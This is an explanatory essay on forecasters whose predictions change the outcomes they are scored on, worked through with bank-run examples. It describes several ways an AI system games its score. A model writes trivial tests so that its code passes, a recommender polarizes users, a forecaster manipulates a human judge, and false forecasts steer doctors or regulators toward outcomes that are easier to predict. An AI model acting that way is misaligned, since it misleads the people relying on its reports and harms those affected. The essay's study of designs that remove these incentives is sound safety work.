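The false forecast of 0.6 costs 0.04 in accuracy on interest rates but saves 0.16 on the bank, because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one with even chances. The path is

interest-rate forecast → withdrawals → bank failure → error on the bank

and it never touches interest rates. The false forecast would pay even if the bank question counted for only slightly more than a quarter as much as the interest-rate question. If depositors were harder to frighten, the system would do best to exaggerate further, up to a forecast of almost 0.8, where the cost in accuracy would equal the saving.

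If the designers instead trained each forecast only on its own error, the best interest-rate forecast would be 0.4 again. The withdrawals would still affect the bank, but training would no longer adjust the interest-rate forecast to reduce the error in the bank forecast.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a similar problem to test training methods. The system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. With squared error, this false prediction adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected error at the current step and removes the other number's whole variance from the expected error at the next. Over a long run, it therefore lowers the total expected error whenever that variance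 is clearly above 0.25.

A forecaster may also gain by changing what people ask it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that a system that cares about its accuracy over many predictions could steer people towards easier questions or change how many they ask. Which strategy helps depends on how the score is calculated. If the designers add up squared errors, an extra question can worsen the total but never improve it, so the system gains when people stop asking. If they average the errors, it gains when people ask about nearly certain events.

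### Forecasts that change the data used to score later ones

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own data. Their main example is a recommender that predicts what people will click on. It may change its users' interests or who its users are. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles, for instance, may drive away moderate readers and keep the ones whose clicks are easier to predict.

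A newspaper could improve its score in the same way without changing how safe any bank is. In the earlier example with equal numbers of weak and strong banks, the best secret forecasts had an average error of 0.15. Suppose the newspaper now publishes its forecasts, depositors ignore them, and weak banks stop filing accounts because of the bad publicity. If the newspaper scores only forecasts for banks that file accounts, its average error falls to 0.09, the figure for strong banks. The path runs from this year's forecasts through the banks' decisions about filing to next year's errors. It creates an incentive only if this year's forecasts are trained to reduce next year's errors too. Retraining on new data doesn't by itself meet that condition.

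Such data can also mislead the people who check the forecaster. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a prediction's effect on the sample used to evaluate it, such as an app's existing users, from its effect on the whole population, such as all potential users. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. If the newspaper checked its forecasts only at banks whose depositors were loyal readers, the forecasts could look very accurate there but be badly wrong elsewhere.

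### Answers scored by a human judge

Sometimes nobody can wait for the outcome. If we ask a system which climate policy will work best over the next hundred years, we can't delay its training for a century to find out. One proposal, called debate, has two systems argue for different answers and rewards the one that convinces a human judge. This removes the path through the future climate, because the judge gives a verdict long before anyone knows the result. It puts another path in its place:

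answer → judge's beliefs → verdict → score

The system can now gain by changing the judge's mind, though no longer by changing the climate to match its answer. Suppose a judge scores a bank forecast by its squared distance from the judge's own estimate after reading the system's argument. A system that could persuade the judge of anything would get a perfect score for any forecast. An opponent that points out mistakes makes persuasion harder, but the system's argument can still affect the score through the judge's estimate. Everitt and colleagues note that the winning answer may be wrong.

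A system that knows what the judge already believes can also please the judge by repeating it. This requires a response incentive on the judge's existing beliefs but no control over them, so protecting the judge from manipulation wouldn't prevent it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, examine a training method in which an overseer rates how useful each action is likely to be later, and the system is trained only on this rating and the action's immediate reward. They acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer. They also found that if the ratings depend on what happened after the action, the system can again learn harmful multi-step plans. A judge of forecasts should therefore give a verdict before seeing the outcome, because otherwise the forecasting system regains an incentive to influence that outcome.

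### Applying the test to a sequence of forecasts

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive covers a single decision, but the interest-rate example has two. We can test one forecast at a time, as with the newspaper's weekly forecasts, and treat the other as an ordinary variable by assigning it a policy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* uses the policy that the system currently expects to follow in future.

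To test the interest-rate forecast, we assume that the system later forecasts a 0.9 probability that the bank will fail if depositors have withdrawn, and 0.5 if they haven't. The total score is the sum of the two forecasts' scores, so we look for directed paths from the interest-rate forecast to either score. Withdrawals, the bank's failure and the later bank forecast, which responds to withdrawals, are all on such paths, but the rise in interest rates isn't. When we test the bank forecast, the interest-rate forecast is an ordinary variable upstream of it, and the only path goes directly from the bank forecast to its own score.

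Farquhar and colleagues use the same method to compare their training scheme with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it, which gives the system a control incentive on every later state and reward. Their scheme trains each action separately, so the incentive covers only the state immediately after the action and the rewards for that step.

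In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training each step separately led to a lower measured reward but better programs. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model used its first output to make its second task easier, much as in the interest-rate example.

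The numerical result depends on which policies we assign to the other forecasts. Suppose the system always forecasts 0.5 for the bank, even after a run. Its expected error on the bank is then 0.25 whatever happens, so the honest interest-rate forecast of 0.4 looks better than a forecast of 0.6, with a total expected error of 0.49 rather than 0.53. If the system always forecasts 0.4 for interest rates, there are no runs, so it loses nothing by always forecasting 0.5 for the bank. Changing either forecast alone does not reduce the total error, but changing both together reduces it to 0.37. Testing the forecasts one at a time can therefore miss a plan that works only if several of them change.

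The graph is more reliable here because the path through withdrawals exists whichever policy we assign. If there were no path, no policy that used only the information shown in the diagram could create the incentive. We could also treat the whole plan as a single decision, which Everitt and colleagues say their framework allows. This catches coordinated changes, but the system chooses the plan before it observes anything, so we can no longer ask which observations an individual forecast responds to.

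Training a system on each error separately does not guarantee good behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an action may score best on its own and also happen to set up a harmful plan. If 0.6 were the honest forecast for interest rates, the system would still publish it and cause the run.

### What happens if an arrow is missing?

All these results assume that the diagram has the right arrows, and data about forecasts and outcomes may not be enough to check this. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of the same situation, one with an arrow from a variable X to the utility and one without it. Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy, but X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive only in the diagram with the arrow.

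For example, the weak bank's trusting depositors withdraw exactly when the forecast is at least 0.5, and the bank's probability of failure then rises from 0.3 to 0.95. In the published-forecast diagram, the withdrawals cause the rise. Another diagram might include the arrows F→A and F→Y but leave out A→Y, on the theory that the bank becomes more likely to fail because other banks read the forecast and stop lending to it. The withdrawals would then be a side effect of the forecast.

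Both diagrams fit the newspaper's records perfectly, and trying out more forecasts wouldn't show which is correct, because high forecasts and withdrawals always occur together. But the diagrams imply different results if a regulator froze deposits after a forecast of 0.95. The probability of failure would fall to 0.3 if the arrow A→Y belongs in the diagram, and would stay at 0.95 if it doesn't. A regulator who trusted the wrong diagram might freeze deposits for no benefit, or fail to freeze them when this could have saved the bank.

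Reversing an arrow can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a modeller draws the bank's accounts as a cause of its health instead of an effect. The new diagram can reproduce the same probabilities, since bad accounts still go with poor health and poor health still goes with failure. But it has no path from the bank's health to the forecast, so the modeller would wrongly conclude that there is no response incentive on the bank's health.

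Older definitions of a causal influence diagram required only that everything the decision affects be downstream of it, so they would accept all four of these diagrams. That requirement is enough for analysing value of information, which depends only on probabilities, but not for the other incentives here. For example, a modeller who reversed the arrow between health and accounts would still correctly conclude that the accounts are worth seeing.

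### Value of control as a warning

If a variable has value of control but the forecaster can't influence it, a path from the variable to the score may already exist. A single overlooked arrow from the forecast could then create an instrumental control incentive. The bank's failure is in this position in the fixed-outcome diagram, and leaking the forecast to depositors would be enough to add such an arrow.

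Suppose the newspaper's forecasts for the weak bank leak one time in ten. A forecast of 0.5 or more then raises the average probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.365. The best forecast is still 0.3, with an expected error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the best forecast that risks a run, which is 0.5. But the forecaster now has an instrumental control incentive on the failure, because the expected error would rise by 0.026 if we scored the forecast of 0.3 while depositors reacted as if it had been 0.95. The overlooked arrow creates this incentive even though it doesn't change the best forecast unless leaks happen more than about 62 per cent of the time, when the forecaster would start causing runs.

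The forecaster can't affect variables upstream of its forecast, such as the bank's present health, but it may affect their later values. If the newspaper publishes monthly, designers should therefore also check whether the diagram is missing arrows from this month's forecast to the bank's health next month.

Designers can start with the variables that would be worth most to the forecaster. In the example with secret forecasts, these were the banks' failures, followed by their health. Everitt and colleagues suggest, by analogy with a 1995 theorem about dependence between variables, that once a path exists, almost any choice of numbers will probably produce an incentive. Designers who discover a new path therefore shouldn't count on the numbers cancelling out, although the incentive may be tiny.

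### Unknown and changing arrows

Designers know how they calculate the score, but they know much less about who will read a forecast and what those readers will do. When designers know that an arrow exists but not how strong its effect is, Everitt and colleagues recommend adding an unobserved variable that determines the relationship. For the bank, this variable could represent whether depositors follow the newspaper. The forecaster then has to choose its forecast using the probability that they do.

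When designers aren't sure which arrows exist, they can repeat the analysis for each plausible diagram. To check for control incentives, they can also put all the plausible arrows into one diagram, as long as this creates no cycles. Extra arrows can only add directed paths, so if the combined diagram rules out an incentive, every diagram with only some of those arrows does too. But for a newspaper with millions of readers, the combined diagram may rule out very little.

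Arrows that exist only in some cases are harder to represent. Suppose the editor reads each forecast and publishes only the alarming ones. The forecast then affects whether depositors will see it, but an ordinary causal influence diagram has to show the same arrows in every case, so it would include F→A even for forecasts she doesn't publish. Everitt and colleagues suggest decision trees for such problems because each branch can have its own structure, though the drawing is much larger. Separate diagrams for published and unpublished forecasts would be simpler, but here they would hide the most important fact, that the forecaster can get its forecast published by making it more alarming.

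## Does scoring only unread forecasts remove the incentive?

A forecast can influence an editor who chooses what to publish, but it can't influence a coin toss. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use a random draw to make sure that nobody reads a forecast that counts towards the score. They call a forecaster that works this way a counterfactual oracle. For the newspaper, the procedure would be:

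1. The system produces its forecast, which goes into a sealed file.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Usually somebody will.
3. If the newspaper is going to print the forecast, the system gets a score of zero whatever happens to the bank, and its task ends there. Only then do readers see the forecast.
4. If the draw hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automatic program waits to see whether the bank fails, then applies a proper scoring rule.

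Let H be 1 if the draw hides the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. With squared error, the score is

S = −H × (F − Y)²

The forecast can't affect the draw, so the system gets its best overall score by scoring as well as possible when the forecast is hidden. A hidden forecast can't affect the bank, so the probability it has to match is a constant, as the argument for proper scoring rules requires. The system's best forecast is therefore P(Y = 1 | E, H = 1), the probability of failure given the accounts and given that nobody reads the forecast.

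A printed forecast gets a score of zero, the best possible under squared error, so the system would gain if the newspaper printed every forecast. This does no harm as long as the draw is random. But if the editor sometimes overrode the draw to print a forecast that worried her, the system could improve its score by making forecasts that worry her.

Everitt and colleagues use a separate diagram for each result of the draw. When people read the answer, the score is always zero, so the diagram has no arrows into the score. When nobody reads it, the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world. In the newspaper example, the missing arrow is F→A. Both diagrams therefore break the path F→A→Y→S.

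### A path with no incentive behind it

Suppose an analyst combines both cases in one diagram by adding H to the published-forecast diagram. H needs an arrow to A, because it determines whether depositors see the forecast, and an arrow to S. All the old arrows have to stay, since each matters for one result of the draw. The path F→A→Y→S therefore remains, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the bank's failure.

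To test whether the incentive is present, we can use the bank whose probability of failure rises gradually with the forecast, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. This function covers only announced forecasts, so suppose that the probability of failure is 0.2 when depositors read nothing, and that the newspaper hides one forecast in ten. The optimal forecast is then 0.2. As before, the scorer still receives this forecast, but we let depositors react as if the newspaper had produced a different one, such as 1.

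| | Share of occasions | Probability of failure with forecast 0.2 | Probability of failure with forecast 1 | Expected error that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 in both cases |
| Printed | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0 in both cases |

The overall expected error is 0.016 either way, and would be the same for any other alternative forecast. On hidden occasions the depositors have no forecast to react to, and on printed occasions their reaction doesn't affect the score. So there is no instrumental control incentive, although the graph admits one.

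This doesn't contradict the theorem, because other functions for the same graph would produce the incentive, such as one that also scored the printed forecasts. The arrows show that the forecast can affect the bank and that the bank can affect the score, but they can't show that the two effects never happen on the same occasion. An analyst who trusted the combined diagram would therefore reject a design that works.

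The forecaster can't affect the draw, so using a separate diagram for each result gives the right answer here. This method failed for the editor who printed only alarming forecasts because the forecast determined which diagram applied.

### Two worlds in one diagram

The design does pass the graphical test when it is drawn as a twin network, which Everitt and colleagues use in their catalogue of safety frameworks. A twin network represents an actual world and a counterfactual one, with shared causes. Balke and Pearl introduced it in 1994 for answering counterfactual questions.

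In the bank example, the actual world keeps the path F→A→Y. The counterfactual world has its own copies of the depositors' action and the outcome, A* and Y*, and nobody there reads the forecast. The bank's health affects both Y and Y*. The score S compares the forecast with Y*, so the only arrows into S are F→S and Y*→S. The test rules out an instrumental control incentive on either outcome because the forecast can affect Y but not Y*, and of the two outcomes, only Y* affects the score.

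The diagram shows what the designers want the system to predict, and randomly hiding some forecasts gives them data about it. They can observe Y* only on days when the forecast is hidden, because Y and Y* are then the same. The hidden days must otherwise resemble the rest, which is another reason to choose them at random. If the newspaper hid only its forecasts for small banks, it would learn little about what large banks do when nobody reads the forecasts about them.

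### What the forecast is worth once somebody reads it

Removing the incentive makes the forecasts that people read less accurate. For the gradual bank, the system reports a 0.2 probability of failure, but the bank fails with probability 0.28 because people read the report. The size of the gap depends on how readers respond to the forecast. The table includes three earlier examples: the weak bank and the failing bank, both with trusting depositors, and the patient whose doctors treat anyone with a forecast of at least 0.5.

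| Case | Forecast from a system scored only when unread | True probability once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual bank | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Weak bank | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Failing bank | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Patient | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The design works for the weak bank, where the system announces 0.3 instead of 0.95, nobody runs, and the forecast is correct. For the gradual bank, its forecast is more accurate than that of a system scored on published forecasts, which would announce 0 and be wrong by 0.2.

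The failing bank is a bad case, because the forecast of 0.6 still causes a run, although the system no longer gains from it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured a similar gap in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, the profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not. By their formula, a network that predicted every hidden-forecast profit exactly would still have an average squared error of about 19 on the forecasts people read, if they asked about every company equally often.

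### Does the forecast describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Someone who reads the answer is not in that situation, and knew when asking that they wouldn't be. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different situation from the one the reader is in. Heitzig also thinks influence is the wrong thing to remove, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on what they learn.

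The objection is right about depositors who want to know how likely the bank is to fail. It is much weaker in the patient's case, because a doctor deciding whether to treat someone wants to know what will happen without treatment, and 0.8 is the correct answer to that question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the related point that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions we can act on to stop them from coming true.

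Another reply is that the counterfactual answer at least has a clear meaning. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, points out that it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, so its definition isn't circular. A self-confirming prediction could be almost anything unless we understand the world very well. Armstrong also suggests asking the same predictor for a forecast with and without assuming that nobody will read it. A large difference would suggest that the forecast could affect events. For the gradual bank, the forecast would be 0.2 with that assumption and 1/3 without it.

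Readers could try to correct the forecast themselves. A single depositor who knows the reaction function can work out that publishing a forecast of 0.2 raises the probability to 0.28. But if all the depositors react as they would to an announcement of 0.28, the probability becomes 0.312. Further corrections move it toward 1/3, the self-consistent forecast that the design was meant to make it unnecessary to find.

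Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, include the effect of publication in the question the predictor answers. The predictor treats publication as an intervention and estimates what would follow from it. For the gradual bank, it would estimate a probability of 0.28 if 0.2 were announced and 1/3 if 1/3 were announced. Each of these questions has a single answer, so the predictor never has to choose between self-consistent forecasts. Separate code chooses what to publish, using explicit rules that people can audit. If no self-consistent forecast exists, the code can choose one that comes close.

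This answers Heitzig's objection that the forecast describes the wrong world, but someone still has to write a rule for choosing a forecast for the weak bank, where 0.3 and 0.95 are both self-consistent. Heitzig would avoid the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. If a single number is required, a rule that selects the less harmful forecast seems much better than minimizing squared error, which selects 0.95 and so leads to the run.

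The designers can also keep the random draw but show readers a substitute whenever the real forecast is hidden. Rubi and Johannes suggest having the system predict what would happen if a simpler forecaster, with a fixed set of probabilities, replaced it. Suppose that whenever the newspaper hides a forecast for the gradual bank, it prints the long-run average of 0.25 instead. The bank then fails with probability 0.3, so the system learns to forecast 0.3. When depositors read that forecast, the true probability is 0.32. The gap between the forecast and the true probability has fallen from 0.08 to 0.02, and the system still can't affect the outcomes it is scored on, as long as it can't influence the replacement.

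### Getting enough scored forecasts

A newspaper that makes one forecast a day and hides one in a hundred will get three or four scored forecasts a year. Hiding more of them speeds up learning but makes the system less useful. Commenters in the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* add that recording a zero for every printed forecast could disrupt learning. If the system has no information about which forecasts the newspaper hid, most of its training data will show a perfect score regardless of the forecast. One commenter suggests skipping the training step after a printed forecast instead.

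They also worry that one of the system's early forecasts, which are close to random because it has learned little, could trigger a run by accident. The obvious precaution is to train the system thoroughly before anybody reads its forecasts, then keep training it with the random draw as conditions change.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the continuing random draw of training episodes distinguishes the design from ordinary training followed by use. Any forecast might turn out to be a training example. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano places the draw after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave well only on the episodes that are drawn.

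The system scores zero whenever people read its forecast, so the score gives it no incentive to be accurate on those occasions. If the system could recognise them, every forecast would be optimal, including one that caused a run. Adding an information link H→F to the combined diagram would therefore leave the newspaper with no guarantee about any forecast it printed.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design that never hides a real forecast. The system learns a model of the world and plans inside a version of it where people always see a blank screen. Real people never see one, so the system has no direct evidence about how they would react. The paper suggests using earlier occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, since that told them equally little. This assumes that depositors who read about the weather behave like depositors who read nothing,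 which the newspaper couldn't check without hiding some forecasts.

Some forecasts are too important to hide. If the draw hides a flood warning, people who would have left their homes will stay. In the medical example, the hospital would learn the patient's untreated risk by withholding treatment the patient needs. Printing a simpler forecast when the better one is hidden reduces this harm but doesn't remove it, because the simpler forecast will miss some cases the better one would have caught.

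Hiding the answer also rules out scoring that requires a person to read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the design to questions that people can specify fully enough for a program to check the answers automatically. Even then, the events needed to score a forecast have to happen while it is hidden. To score a forecast of whether a treatment works, for example, somebody has to give the treatment without having seen the forecast.

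### Asking again, or asking somebody else

If the newspaper hides a forecast about a bank that everyone is worried about, the editor will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again, because the first forecast would then be scored in a world where people had read another answer to the same question. Rubi and Johannes think users will do it anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question.

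Suppose the newspaper repeats the question until it gets a forecast it can print. If the system gives the same forecast p every time, depositors always end up reading p, so the gradual bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.4p even on the occasions that are scored. The result is the same as if the newspaper scored its published forecasts, and the best policy is again to announce 0.

No hidden forecast affects the printed one, so testing each forecast separately would reveal no problem. The incentive comes from choosing one policy for all the forecasts. A training method that adjusted each answer while treating the others as fixed would instead lead the system to report 1/3. Neither approach would lead it to report 0.2, the forecast the design was meant to produce.

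Two forecasters can cause the same problem even if nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if people couldn't read its answer but could read the other oracle's. If the oracles keep adjusting to each other, they can settle only on self-consistent forecasts.

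With two forecasters, the weak bank could suffer a run that neither has an incentive to cause. Suppose two newspapers each hide one forecast in ten, and depositors withdraw if they read a forecast of at least 0.5 in either paper. If both papers announce 0.3, there is no run and both are right. But if one announces a high probability, depositors usually run even when the other paper's forecast is hidden. The other paper then does best to announce 0.885, which gives the first the same reason to keep its forecast high. Neither paper can stop the runs by changing only its own forecast.

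A commenter on Dai's post raises this problem and mentions a possible solution, in which the forecasters share one random draw. Each would then learn from occasions when nobody had read either forecast, and both would announce 0.3. With independent draws, both forecasts would be hidden on only one occasion in a hundred. Sharing a draw seems feasible for two newspapers, but much less so for competing companies or for every trader with a private forecasting system.

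### Questions that are safe to answer in public

For some questions, hiding the answer is unnecessary because publication doesn't change which answer is best. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these questions "top answer preserving". They introduce the idea for a system that has to choose from a short list of permitted answers, which people always read. If R(a) is the score for answer a and ∅ is a blank answer, the condition is

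argmax 𝔼[R(a) | readers see ∅] = argmax 𝔼[R(a) | readers see a]

where argmax means the answer that gives the highest value. The system then gives the same answer in public that a counterfactual oracle would give.

None of the probability questions about the three banks passes this test, because the best forecasts are 0, 0.95 and 0.95 when published and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 when nobody reads them. A coarser question may do better. Suppose the newspaper asks only whether the bank will fail and gives one point for a correct answer, and that depositors react to "yes" as they would to a forecast of 1 and to "no" as they would to a forecast of 0.

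| Bank | Answer | Chance of being right if readers see a blank | Chance of being right if readers see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual bank | No | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradual bank | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weak bank | No | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weak bank | Yes | 0.3 | 0.95 |

For the gradual bank, "no" is the better answer in both columns, so the newspaper can safely print it. For the weak bank, publication makes "yes" the better answer instead of "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this kind of question, where the system can make an unlikely event likely by predicting it.

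Passing the test doesn't remove the instrumental control incentive. If the scorer received "no" for the gradual bank but depositors read "yes", the chance of being right would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so the answer still affects the score through the bank. Passing means only that this effect is too weak to change the system's choice. To apply the test, the newspaper has to estimate how depositors would react to each permitted answer, but a yes-or-no question requires only two estimates rather than a whole curve.

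## Can a different scoring target or scoring rule remove the incentive?

Counterfactual oracles are scored only on forecasts that nobody reads. A newspaper that must publish every forecast needs another way to stop its readers' reactions from improving the score. It can score the forecast against something other than the real outcome, or it can still score against the real outcome but change the question or the scoring formula.

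### Scoring against a model

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues return to the social media recommender that can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

Systems can learn this kind of strategy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard method. It consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, then had more success with later recommendations that matched their new views.

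Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward, but the arrow from posts to influenced opinions remains. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which the designers want because it leads the system to choose posts that users like.

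The model has to predict what the original user would click on. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives an example in which a site suggests five posts in turn and users leave at the first one they don't click. They click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40 per cent of the time, but reading it makes them like pandas so much that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts get two clicks on average, while five cat posts get about one. A model of the users' original opinions gives every panda post a 40 per cent chance of a click, so the recommender shows cat posts.

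Now suppose the designers train the model on records of users who saw a series of panda posts. These users clicked on 77 per cent of the panda posts they were shown, because the ones who stayed had become fans. The model will rate pandas above cats, and the recommender will turn people into panda fans again. The recommender has no control incentive on users' opinions, but the model's click estimates already include the effect of changing them.

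Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it alone. The commenter points out that learning from only one post per user would leave much less data. Pooling the records of similar users would provide more data but make it hard to tell original opinions from influenced ones.

A newspaper could similarly score forecasts against a model's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail. This removes the path F→A→Y→S, because the real outcome no longer affects the score. But suppose the model was trained on weak banks with trusting depositors, and the newspaper had announced 0.3 for half of them and 0.95 for the rest. About 62.5 per cent of these banks failed, so the model's estimate is 0.625. The forecaster scores best by announcing this number, which causes the depositors to run. A model trained on weak banks that had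 no published forecast would estimate 0.3, so the forecaster would announce 0.3 and the depositors would not run.

Even if the model is good, a forecaster that can see its estimate only has to copy it, whereas a recommender still has to choose posts. The forecaster would be more useful if the model received later information, such as the bank's loan losses over the following month, because the forecaster would then have to predict the estimate. But the designers would need to know that the forecast couldn't affect those losses. The forecaster would also lose points for disagreeing with the model even when the model was wrong.

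### Leaving out effects through a protected variable

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* treats scoring against a model of original opinions as a special case of a general method. Designers first choose a "delicate" part of the world, one that deliberate action could easily harm and that is hard to specify a reward for. Users' political beliefs are an example. The price of a financial asset might be another, since deliberately moving it could be illegal market manipulation.

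The method compares each possible action with a default action. It counts the action's effects on the reward only along permitted paths, and gives the delicate variables the values they would have had under the default. If the newspaper protects the depositors' action A and chooses a default forecast d₀, the objective for a forecast p is

𝔼[S(p, A_d₀)]

This is the expected score if the scorer receives p but depositors react as they would to d₀. The definition of an instrumental control incentive also separated a forecast's direct effect on the score from its effect through depositors, but did so to detect the incentive. Training the forecaster on this expected score removes the incentive. The objective's diagram has no arrow F→A, although real depositors still read the forecast.

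The best forecast can depend heavily on the default. For the weak bank, it is 0.3 if the default is 0.3, and 0.95 if the default is 0.95. With the higher default, the objective is calculated as if depositors will run regardless of what the newspaper announces. For the bank whose probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.4p, a default of 0 leads to a forecast of 0.2, and only a default of 1/3 leads to a forecast that remains correct once published.

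The paper recommends setting the delicate variable's default value by simulating what would follow from a policy the designers trust. If they can't do this, they can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or keep it at its present value. The default must not depend on the system's current action, since that would restore the incentive.

Experiments can't always measure the quantities this objective requires. Suppose an alarming forecast lowers the bank's share price, which makes failure more likely both directly and by frightening depositors. If the newspaper protects only the depositors' action, the objective combines the direct effect of the lower price with the withdrawals that would have followed the default forecast and its higher price. No experiment can observe this combination, because the same bank can't have both prices at once. The designers need a simulation or further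 assumptions about how the variables are related.

### No reward for influence, but influence all the same

In the paper's first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent trained as if the person would stay where they are takes the long way.

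When this second agent had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, since the path was clear. The agent therefore responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it. A forecaster trained this way could still take account of a bank run that somebody else had started.

The second experiment used the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with ten user types and ten topics. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and more likely to return after a good recommendation. The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system gain from their loyalty. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy.

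But users' preferences still drifted, even when the recommender chose topics at random, because users grew to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they kept showing users the same topics. The paper calls a delicate variable "stable" if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and acknowledges that stability is hard to prove.

If the default is to publish nothing, depositors at the weak bank are stable by this definition, but those at the failing bank are not. The forecast of 0.6 still causes a run at the failing bank, as it does with a counterfactual oracle.

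### A forecast for each possible reaction

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each reaction readers might have. For the weak bank, the newspaper could announce a 0.3 probability of failure if depositors leave their money in and 0.95 if they withdraw it. Both numbers stay correct whatever the depositors do after reading them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly gives separate temperature forecasts for different emissions scenarios.

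Boeken and colleagues call the target of such a forecast "forecast-invariant" if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Once we know what readers did, the published forecast makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome. This solves the problem in the Covid-19 example, where no single forecast could be correct, because the forecaster can correctly announce that there will be many infections without social distancing and few with it.

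They prove that a graph guarantees a correct conditional forecast exactly when A d-separates the forecast F from the outcome Y. If a path from F to Y does not pass through A, they can construct a model in which the outcome always contradicts the forecast. A forecaster that sees the bank's accounts has to condition on them as well, because the accounts carry information about both the forecast and the bank's health.

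The newspaper might not meet this condition if other banks read an alarming forecast and stop lending, which would make the bank's failure more likely even if depositors did nothing. The newspaper could fix this by giving a separate forecast for each way lenders might respond.

Depositors who know something about the bank that isn't in its accounts are harder to deal with. A run after a reassuring forecast suggests that they have heard bad news, while a run after an alarming one may only mean that they believed the newspaper. The probability of failure given a run therefore depends on the newspaper's forecast. In the graph, the depositors' action is a collider between the forecast and the bank's health, so conditioning on it opens a blocked path between them. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

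### Changing the decision with an untested forecast

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, it may not get the best score. Suppose a regulator can try to save a troubled bank by arranging a merger, which would succeed with probability 0.6, or by giving it a loan, which would succeed with probability 0.1. The regulator chooses the option with the higher forecast. The newspaper scores only the forecast for that option, because nobody will find out whether the other would have worked.

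| Forecast for the merger | Forecast for the loan | Regulator's choice | Expected squared error | Chance of saving the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | merger | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | loan | 0.09 | 0.1 |

By understating the merger's chances, the forecaster gets the regulator to choose the loan, whose likely failure is easier to predict than the merger's outcome. The false forecast about the merger is never scored because the merger doesn't happen, and the forecast about the loan is correct. Conditioning on A stops the forecast from influencing the right answer to each question, but the path F→A→Y→S remains, and the forecaster scores better by using it.

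*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit with the same problem. Patients of a certain type die with probability 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. If the forecaster reports both risks honestly, doctors give the care and the expected error is 0.16. The forecaster can lower its expected error by falsely reporting a risk above 0.9 with the care, while still reporting the true risk of 0.9 without it. The doctors then withhold the care, and the expected error falls to 0.09.

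Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They proved that if a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that this person chooses the best one. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to say which they prefer.

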